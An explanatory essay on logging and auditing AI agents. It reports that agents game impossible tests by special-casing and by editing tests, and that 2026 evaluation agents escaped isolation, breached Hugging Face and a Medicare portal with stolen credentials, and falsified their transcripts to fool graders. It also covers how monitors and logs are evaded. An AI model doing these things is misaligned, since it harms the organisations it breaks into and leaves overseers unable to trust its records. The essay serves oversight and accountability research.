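In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks from the public benchmark ImpossibleBench that they could not complete honestly. Suppose an agent has to write a program that adds two numbers, and one of the tests wrongly expects 2 + 2 to give 5. A correct program fails that test, but the agent can pass it by adding a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2, which programmers call special-casing. Since no correct program can pass, any agent that passes has cheated, and nobody has to judge its intentions.

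Each agent worked in an isolated environment and could not reach the computer's other files. A recorder that Ghosh had developed ran outside that environment and signed a log of every command. After the agent finished, the computer reran the tests on a copy of the agent's work.

With no notice that it was being recorded, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model from Anthropic, cheated on 39 of 90 tasks that contained one wrong test. The stronger Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of 90 and the weaker Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. No model passed a task in which two tests contradicted each other, because a single special case cannot satisfy both.

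### One added sentence

Ghosh then reran Sonnet on 60 of the tasks that had one wrong test, ending its instructions with a different sentence each time. He also gave it 30 tasks with their original tests to see whether the sentences harmed honest work.

| Sentence added | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Passes on 30 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 | 29 |
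| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 | 28 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 29 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 | 28 |

When Ghosh reran the same 60 tasks with the recording notice, Sonnet stopped cheating on 16 and started cheating on none. If the notice had no effect, the chance of that would be about 1 in 65,000, the same as getting 16 heads in a row. Ghosh later repeated the comparison with a fresh baseline and found 6 cheats with the notice and 24 without it. He measured no loss in honest work, though only a large loss would show up in 30 tasks.

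The cheats that remained after the notice about an AI reviewer were harder for simple software to find. Fixed rules that search the log for signs of cheating missed 8 of these 9 cheats, compared with 15 of 41 in the baseline runs. An AI judge that read the log caught all 9. A second principal that counted cheats with fixed rules alone would therefore overestimate how much the notice reduced cheating.

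The count of cheats also left out some tampering. In one run with the recording notice and another with the plain rule, Sonnet edited the incorrect test so that it would always pass, ran the tests, and then restored the original. The final files looked normal, and only the signed log recorded the edits.

*Truthgate* is a single-author preprint, and its results on notices come almost entirely from one model, one kind of task and one wording of each sentence. Ghosh planned to repeat the later tests with a second model but stopped when he reached his budget limit. The baseline rate of cheating also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on similar impossible tasks, with or without a notice. Its instructions told it to follow the written specification and not to modify the tests.

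### A shell described as unrecorded

When truck drivers' hours were recorded, they compensated by speeding, and Ghosh looked for a similar shift in Sonnet's behavior. He told Sonnet that the session was recorded, but also gave it a second shell (a tool for running commands) that he described as private and "not recorded or reviewed". In fact, he logged both shells.

Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, compared with 6 under the ordinary recording notice, and did not use the private shell for any of the four cheats. It used that shell in seven runs, to do trial calculations and read the tests. In one of those runs it later cheated with its ordinary tools and disclosed this in its final report.

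The result rules out a complete shift but not a partial one. The experiment had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a return to the baseline level of cheating, but only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a shift half that size. Writing the special case in the private shell would also do little to help an agent avoid detection, because the code still had to go into the program that Sonnet handed in, where any reviewer could read it.

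### Following a rule or avoiding detection

In the deterrence model, a notice works by raising the expected sanction. None of the sentences Ghosh tested mentioned a sanction, and the most effective one did not mention an observer. On seven tasks Sonnet cheated after the notice about an AI reviewer but not after the plain rule, and the reverse never happened. The notices may therefore have worked by reminding the model of the norm that a programmer should solve the problem as written. Ghosh acknowledges that his data cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which the model expected to be detected.

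The models' final reports also suggest that they did not fear detection, since an agent worried about being caught would be unlikely to confess so readily. When Ghosh asked for these reports, the models named the special case in all 55 cheats of his main study, including the nine after the notice about an AI reviewer. But he had asked for anything the user should know, which invites disclosure, and confessing had no consequences. Before he asked, Sonnet had not mentioned its special case in any of 47 cheats.

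The norm explanation also has a problem, because two of the notices worked well without stating any rule. "This session is recorded" does not mention special-casing, so Sonnet must have supplied the norm itself. The notice about an AI reviewer did mention cheating, yet it worked no better than the recording notice. A third possibility is that a notice changes what the agent takes the task to be. If only tests will check the program, the goal may seem to be passing them, but a reader would presumably want a program that works.

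A later pilot shows how much the rest of the instructions can matter. Ghosh required a written report and told Sonnet not to open a file of credentials or use the network. Sonnet cheated on one of 40 tasks, although Ghosh mentioned a reviewer in only half of them. At the earlier rate, Sonnet would have cheated in about seven of the 20 runs that didn't mention a reviewer. A monitoring notice cannot explain the drop in those runs, but several other things had changed at once, so the cause is unclear.

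These explanations have different consequences for the hospital. If the agent is avoiding detection, the notice should stop working once the agent has reason to think that nobody reads the log. If the agent is following a norm, whether anyone reads the log matters less, but the vendor writes the agent's instructions and can add some that conflict with the norm. The hospital would then want the contract to fix the wording of the rule and the log to include the agent's full instructions.

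### Notices that did little or backfired

Notices have had much weaker effects in other experiments. Ozer and a colleague earlier told agents that an auditor would review their file changes, but this hardly affected cheating on impossible tasks. Telling them that the specification took priority over the tests did reduce cheating, which fits Ghosh's finding that a plain rule works better than a notice.

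*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports experiments in which two copies of a small DeepSeek model were told to maximise profit while setting prices for rival sellers over 300 rounds. The researchers measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 1 is the profit under a monopoly.

| Notice added | Instructions to maximise profit | Instructions that also hint at cooperation |
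|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| The government is monitoring your behaviour | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| The government is monitoring your thoughts | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| The government is monitoring both | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The drop from 0.44 to 0.28 could be chance, since the margins of error are about 0.14 and 0.18. The rise from 0.32 to 0.62 is harder to attribute to chance, but it was one of nine such comparisons, and the researchers do not explain why monitoring an agent's thoughts would increase collusion.

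The small model also responded badly to a plain rule against collusion, raising its prices further and earning less. GPT-5.4, a more capable model from OpenAI, followed the same rule almost perfectly, and its collusion score fell from 0.20 to zero. The paper gives no result for GPT-5.4 with a monitoring notice, so the weak results for notices come from a model that may have been unable to compete sensibly even when told to.

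Ozer and colleagues placed 1,260 agents, drawn from seven models, in teams that shared a chat. Each agent received an impossible coding task and an instruction not to discuss it with the others. Half the teams also received the sentence "The team chat is logged and reviewed by a human auditor." The researchers expected this sentence to reduce forbidden posts, but 6.3 per cent of the agents who received it posted about their task, compared with 3.2 per cent of those who did not.

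Few agents posted, about 20 without the notice and 40 with it. Most of them ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which posted fairly often either way. Among the other six models, the published percentages imply that only one agent posted without the notice and 16 with it.

Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and 12 of the 68 addressed "the team lead". Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report to, not as a threat. If so, the notice led agents to break a rule in a way that a second principal might welcome. The hospital would probably like its vendor's agent to write in the log that an invoice looks wrong, even if the vendor told it not to discuss invoices.

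Cheating on the code was three to eight percentage points lower in teams with the notice, but this comparison was exploratory and the notice concerned only the chat. A message that described acceptable conduct without mentioning detection had a similar effect. When a scripted teammate said it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report, 55.7 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 62.9 per cent when the teammate said nothing.

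A notice can also change how a model writes without changing what it does. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious. They told some groups that university researchers or an AI auditor were evaluating them, and others that nobody was. Over a debate, the range of vocabulary grew by 24.9 per cent in groups told about researchers, 22.2 per cent in those told about an AI auditor and 20.6 per cent in those told nobody was evaluating them, but the arguments were much the same.

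Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that models respond more strongly to human observers than to automated ones, but their data do not establish this, because the three figures being compared do not differ significantly from one another. Vocabulary differed significantly only between debates observed by human researchers and debates for a human audience that was not evaluating them. The debaters had no rule to break, so the study does not show whether observation deters misconduct.

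### Telling agents the odds

If agents respond to expected detection, they should comply less when they learn that detection is unlikely. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with 12 models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. For an order of toner, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

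When given only the rule, ten of the 12 models always chose a certified supplier. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Five models still always complied. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent in Gemma 4 31B, and fell less in the other five.

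Neither explanation alone accounts for these results. An agent that cared only about sanctions would not have obeyed a rule with no stated penalty, and one that only followed rules would have ignored the odds. Some models apparently follow a rule until they receive figures that let them treat the fine as a price. Truthfully telling an agent how few log entries anyone reads could therefore lead to more violations than stating the rule alone.

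Okamoto and colleagues also found that a manager's request to save money could make agents stop following the regulation, although it was still in their instructions. The vendor could have the same effect on the hospital's agent without mentioning the log.

Agents seem to follow incentives less reliably when they have to work out the payoffs themselves. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports under different audit policies. When the researchers wrote the expected payoff beside each option, the models nearly always followed the incentive, reporting truthfully under one policy and suppressing information under another. When the models had only a description of the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest expected payoff. A log might therefore fail to deter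 an agent because the agent does not work out how the log changes its incentives.

The possibility of punishment can also have little effect on AI agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and AI agents in a game in which players contribute tokens. When players could punish one another, people's final contributions rose by about 12 tokens, while the agents' fell slightly.

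### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Ghosh's tasks would suit a more decisive test that varies the rule and the chance of detection independently, because the two explanations predict different results for such a test.

| Instructions | If Sonnet avoids detection | If Sonnet follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Do not special-case tests, and nobody records or reviews this session | Cheating rises towards the baseline | Cheating stays near 1 in 60 |
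| This session is recorded, and a person reviews 1 session in 100 | More cheating than if a person reviews every session | About the same cheating as if a person reviews every session |

The test would also need a neutral sentence, such as one naming the programming language version, because any addition to the instructions might make the agent more careful. Ghosh did not include one. Other models would need testing too, since they may respond less to a plain rule. In *ai emotions and aligned behavior*, a small project on LessWrong, a note that included "do not cheat" reduced cheating by DeepSeek V4 Pro only from 83 to 67 per cent.

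Even then, the results would depend on whether the agent believed the sentences. To find out whether an agent can learn from a real record, researchers have to vary how often somebody checks its work and what happens after a check. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) did this while training small models with an automatic grader that could score an answer above its quality. More accurate graders then audited some of the answers and penalized those whose scores were too far above their quality.

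Wang and colleagues kept the expected fine constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, although the simplest deterrence model predicts the same result at any frequency. Raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 per cent increased the trained model's win rate in comparisons by about four percentage points, while rare severe audits barely improved on having none. When the audits targeted answers above a fixed suspicion threshold, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, which they call a first sign of evasion.

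These audits changed the models themselves, which a notice in the instructions does not do. The hospital's log could have a similar effect only if someone used its records to train a later version of the agent.

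## What did records reveal in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Ghosh could read every command his agents ran because he had built the recorder and controlled the computer. Outsiders usually see much less. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of other organisations, and what those organisations could learn about the intrusions depended heavily on records the two companies held.

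### What companies record about their agents

An agent works in a loop. The language model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software typically keeps a transcript of the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, the model's intermediate reasoning and its replies. How much of this the user sees depends on the software and its settings. The hospital might see only "12 invoices paid", while the vendor has a record of every step.

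Even a full transcript may not be enough to judge what an agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties an auditor needs. The examples below apply them to the hospital.

| Property | The auditor's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The entry gives the payee and the sum, and not just the fact of a payment |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log includes an earlier attempt that a rule blocked |
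| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The log shows whether a person approved the payment |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names whoever delegated the task to the agent |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Nobody can change an entry unnoticed |

A single missing field can prevent a log from showing whether an agent complied with its contract. For example, if the contract requires a person to approve payments above $10,000, a log with no field for approvals cannot show whether anyone approved them, no matter how many entries it has.

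Evidence integrity is among the most neglected of the five. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues survey protect the record cryptographically or make tampering evident. One approach that uses a hash chain covers a model's training and deployment but not an agent's individual actions. The survey covers mainly research papers, so it is weak evidence of what companies do.

Aegis is a program that checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Protecting the record added little delay in tests, as with the Agent Flight Recorder. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Recording alone raises no false alarms, but Aegis's checks raised them on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 40,000 calls a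 month would set off about 480 false alarms, which is the kind of trouble the hospital's vendor feared.

The format of the records is also unsettled. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Each record has 11 required fields, including the time, the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. Like Emirdag's proposal, this is an Internet-Draft with no official standing, and it was due to expire on 29 September 2026 unless renewed.

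Sharif's format, like Figuera's scheme, stores only hashes of what the agent sent to a tool and what came back, so the hospital would still need the vendor's transcript to read them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

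Many of the tasks were probably impossible, like Ghosh's, though nobody had intended them to be. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through a shared server that supplied their software, used it as a message board, and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

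OpenAI held two detailed records of this: the agents' transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and the message board the agents had created themselves. OpenAI's staff and alarms had also picked up several signs of trouble before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
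| 27 June | An alarm reported suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | Staff on call advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | After the shared server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and, a day later, linked its agents to Hugging Face |

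Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed the earlier signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet recognise how significant the message board was. People had therefore read parts of the record, but their findings did not reach anyone who both understood them and could act on them.

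The logs from 26 May also showed agents using exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's site, 46 days before the July attack. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected. Hugging Face would still have had good reason to want to know about the May activity, and a second principal with live access might have seen it that day.

The alarm on 19 July went off because the agents had started attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not because of anything they had done to Hugging Face. They had first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems more than eight days earlier. One incident cannot establish a pattern, but a company has an obvious reason to put its alarms where they protect the company.

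Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The transcripts that identified the attackers were on OpenAI's computers, but nobody had connected them to the breach.

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face worked out from its own records alone who was responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the breach, and that its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's shared server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*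 (Willison, 2026) recounts this exchange. It is the same check as comparing the vendor's log with the hospital's bank statement, except that each company held only part of the evidence and did not know the rest existed.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. It then invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

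The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and locked it away, even from its own researchers.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. None of them covered how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had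 over 100. But METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though METR has less reason to mislead them than OpenAI does.

Unlike an air accident investigator, METR had no right to the record and depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced its judgement calls while drafting and negotiating the text. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to the log would not have had to consider this.

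OpenAI showed considerable goodwill. On the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back to study 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. A less cooperative company could have stopped after the first two visits, and the public might not have known that the resulting account was less complete.

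### What the transcripts added

According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents divided up the work, and some accepted near-certain failure on their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

Hugging Face could see from its own systems what the agents did, but not why. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found in the transcripts that agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some wrote that it might be unethical, yet very few held back. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did. Some noted that they had no user to tell. In contrast, the agents that Ozer and colleagues tested had seen a notice that a human auditor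 would read their chat, which may be why some tried to report a faulty test.

The two August reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. When METR had software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. The difference is one of emphasis, since most of the agents showed both interests and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. The public can compare the two accounts only because someone besides OpenAI read the transcripts.

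The records also helped OpenAI correct its training. It reviewed old training runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that produced the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it for the result.

Saved transcripts also let a company test a monitor on a past incident. OpenAI ran an existing review program on some of the transcripts and reports that the program would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also claims that monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after learning what had happened. OpenAI's report does not include how many false alarms the same monitors would raise on ordinary work.

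### Gaps and false entries

METR tested whether its transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the point in a transcript where an agent wrote each one. A message with no matching action would point to a missing or incomplete transcript. From this test, METR estimated that its set included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, but captured only a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board. Some transcripts had lost material when an agent's environment restarted, and others seemed to end too early.

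The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Sharif's format would have made this work unnecessary, since it requires a time on every record.

More seriously, agents had tampered with the record. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the hidden text in the intended way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and METR got figures of around half with looser criteria. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the hidden text too early, because it would then show up in their transcripts.

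A notice about an AI reviewer cut cheating sharply in Ghosh's tests, but these agents kept cheating even though they expected an automated reader. The two cases are only loosely comparable because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, the agents encouraged one another, and there was no comparison group that didn't expect a check. The expected check may therefore have reduced cheating somewhat, but it also led agents to work on making the record look clean.

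The agents could easily edit the log files within their reach, and many did. These edits didn't affect the real transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by another mechanism. METR found no case of an agent changing an entry already in the real transcript, which is good evidence for keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach.

Agents also created false entries by breaking into the system that carried out their commands. They made it run one command while the transcript showed another, or return a made-up result. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases it saw were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed any of these entries, because they were false from the start.

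OpenAI's account seems to differ from METR's. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR saw falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may be counting only changes to existing entries and not false new ones. Neither report settles this. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its remit. A second principal would want to know which version the monitors read, since the value of the whole record depends on it.

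The message board had weaker protection than the transcripts. OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on and could probably have deleted or changed messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so to any important extent. If OpenAI had given an outsider a fingerprint of the board every hour, METR could have checked most of the messages against those fingerprints.

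### The analysts were AI agents too

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the second model in the attack, where it ran about 5 per cent of the agents.

METR found that these analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no cases of analysts lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

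A log is of limited use to a second principal that cannot afford to analyse it. Without OpenAI's free credits, METR would have had to pay about $400,000 for computing alone. The hospital's payment log would be far shorter and simpler, but if the hospital used software to search it, that software should not use the same model as the vendor's agent.

METR also left some factual questions open. For example, it does not know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which helped end the attack.

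### Breaches that came to light months later

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. In the third case, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

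| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June |
| The company learned of it | 20 July | By 30 July | August |
| Disclosure | To Hugging Face on 20 July | To the public on 30 July | To the Australian government on 10 September |
| Time from first action to disclosure | 9 days | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 84 days |

The delay was the shortest of the three in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had raised the alarm itself. The victim's public announcement gave OpenAI something to compare with its own findings. An organisation that doesn't notice an incident has to wait until the AI company reads its old records and decides to disclose what it found.

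The Medicare case had two separate delays. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn of the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. If it knew before 26 August, it took longer than the 15 days that the EU's AI Act will normally allow for reporting a serious incident. A log held for the Australian government could have shortened the first delay only if someone in the government had been reading it. It would have removed the second, because the government would not have had to wait for OpenAI to report the access.

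OpenAI was reviewing millions of past runs in the summer of 2026, which is one way an action from June could be discovered in August. If the companies had kept transcripts only as long as a cockpit voice recorder keeps sound, such a review would have found nothing.

The Medicare case also shows how much depends on who sets the scope of an investigation. The access took place eight days before the period that OpenAI had opened to METR. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start because a model had first gained administrator control of the shared server that day, but METR could not check this independently. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's technical report mentions the Medicare access, though both appeared in the month OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI's report leaves it out because its account of other victims covers only those the agents reached during the Hugging Face attack.

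METR had proposed broader terms for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Broader access would have let METR investigate why the July agents behaved as they did. To find the Medicare access, it would also have needed the right to choose which dates to investigate.

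## What protects the recorded party from the holder of the log?

An outside investigator who could choose the dates and search the records would learn more than METR did, but a company may have honest reasons to refuse that access. The hospital's vendor could object to the log for the same reasons. The entries may reveal how the vendor's product works, and whoever holds them could add a false one and blame the vendor. The hospital might also use the log for something the vendor never agreed to, such as bargaining over the price.

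### A sensor on another state's soil

Arms-control engineers faced this problem during the Cold War. To check a ban on nuclear tests, one state, the monitor, would place seismic sensors on the territory of another, the host. The monitor worried that the host would alter the readings on their way out, and the host worried that a sealed foreign box would transmit more than the treaty allowed. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* uses "certification" for the process that meets the host's need to protect sensitive information without disrupting the facility.

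In a series of papers including *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explained how the host can read every message without being able to forge one. Suppose a message consists of a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros, and the sensor encrypts all 64 bits together. The monitor accepts a message only if it decrypts to something that ends in 16 zeros. A host that invents an encrypted message without the encryption key has one chance in 65,536 of passing this test.

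With an ordinary cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts. The host cannot have that key in advance, because it could then forge readings, so it can check a message for smuggled information only after the message has been sent. With a two-key cipher, the sensor encrypts with a secret key, and the host receives a different key that only decrypts. The host can then read each message and check that it contains only the expected reading before forwarding it. Digital signatures work on the same principle.

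The vendor could ask for the same arrangement. It would read each entry before the recorder sent it to the hospital, and could confirm that the entry contained the payee and the sum but not the agent's instructions. The check could still miss a hidden message, because Simmons found that some signature schemes can carry one that the host cannot detect. Desmedt responded in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* with a design that provably prevents this.

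### Neither forge nor disown

The host still has no protection against a monitor that built the sensor and kept a copy of its secret key. *The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986) describes a customer-broker scenario in which the receiver forges messages and attributes them to the sender, and the sender disowns messages he sent. A broker might invent an order to sell shares, or a customer might deny a real order after the price has risen.

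Under a test-ban treaty, a monitor that can forge readings could fabricate evidence of an explosion, and a host that had tested a bomb could claim the evidence was fabricated. An outsider could not tell these cases apart. The monitor therefore has its own reason to give up the ability to forge readings, since others can dismiss any record it could have forged.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) solves this by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. In a simple version, each side seals its own signing device inside the sensor, and a reading counts only if it has both signatures. The table applies the scheme's four properties to the hospital and its vendor.

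| Property | For the hospital and the vendor |
|---|---|
| Nobody has to keep any of the data secret from a participant | The vendor can inspect every entry before it leaves |
| No group smaller than all the parties can forge data undetected | Neither side can invent a payment on its own |
| No party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data | The vendor cannot make the hospital doubt the log by leaking the vendor's own key |
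| An outside arbiter can satisfy itself that the data are authentic | A court need not take either side's word |

With only two keys, the third and fourth properties conflict. If the vendor leaked its key, the hospital would still trust the log because its own key was safe, but a court would know that the hospital could now forge entries alone. A third key held by a neutral party would resolve the conflict, as would an anchored fingerprint from before the leak.

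After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons declared the technical solution complete in a 1988 paper. But he assumed that the sensor measures correctly and that the parties can cheat only by manipulating the data. Two signatures would not have helped against the officials in Xi'an who allegedly covered air sensors with cotton.

### Answering a false accusation

A treaty sensor has one job, whereas the hospital, the vendor and the bank all send one another messages and could all be at fault. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for networks of computers whose owners may not trust each other. It makes two guarantees:

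- **Completeness:** If a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct computer, every correct computer eventually exposes or permanently suspects either the offender or a faulty accomplice that passed on the effects. The same permanent suspicion falls on a computer that never acknowledges a correct computer's message.
- **Accuracy:** No correct computer ever exposes another correct computer or suspects it forever.

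A computer is exposed when there is proof against it. Being suspected means only that it has not answered, and the suspicion ends when it does. If the vendor's network failed for an hour, the hospital's computers might mark the vendor as suspected until it replied.

Each computer keeps its own hash-chained log. When it sends a message, it includes a signed fingerprint of its log, and the receiver returns a signed fingerprint with the acknowledgement. An entry for an incoming message must contain the sender's signature, so nobody can invent a message from somebody else.

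If the hospital orders a payment to Birch Linen and later denies doing so, the vendor can produce the hospital's signed order. If the hospital claims that the vendor ignored an instruction to stop, it needs the vendor's signed acknowledgement to prove that the instruction arrived. Without one, it can only challenge the vendor to acknowledge the instruction now.

Other computers, called witnesses, regularly fetch each log and check the owner's behaviour by feeding the recorded inputs into a reference copy of its software and comparing the results with the recorded outputs. Completeness can fail if a computer and all its witnesses are dishonest. Accuracy, which protects the recorded party, is the firmer guarantee. It does not depend on honest witnesses, because anyone can recheck the signed evidence behind an accusation.

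This is hard to apply to an AI agent because replay works only if the same input always gives the same output, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A designer could record the model's answers as inputs and replay only the software around the model. That would show whether the vendor's payment rules ran correctly, but not whether the model had good reason to choose a payment.

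Haeberlen and colleagues also note that their system cannot easily detect when a computer misreports outside events, such as a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A fault in the reference software would be worse for the recorded party, because the replay would repeat the error and appear to confirm it.

### The Post Office as keeper of the evidence

The UK Post Office Horizon scandal involved faulty software and a record that one side controlled. Sub-postmasters run many British post offices as independent businesses. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, to record the branches' transactions. If a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office generally demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference.

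Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him, and he defended himself without a lawyer. In 2007 he lost and had to pay about £26,000, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions. It was also the alleged victim and the investigator, and it controlled access to the evidence. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it was not. The sub-postmasters had little chance of producing any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the detailed data and the lists of known faults.

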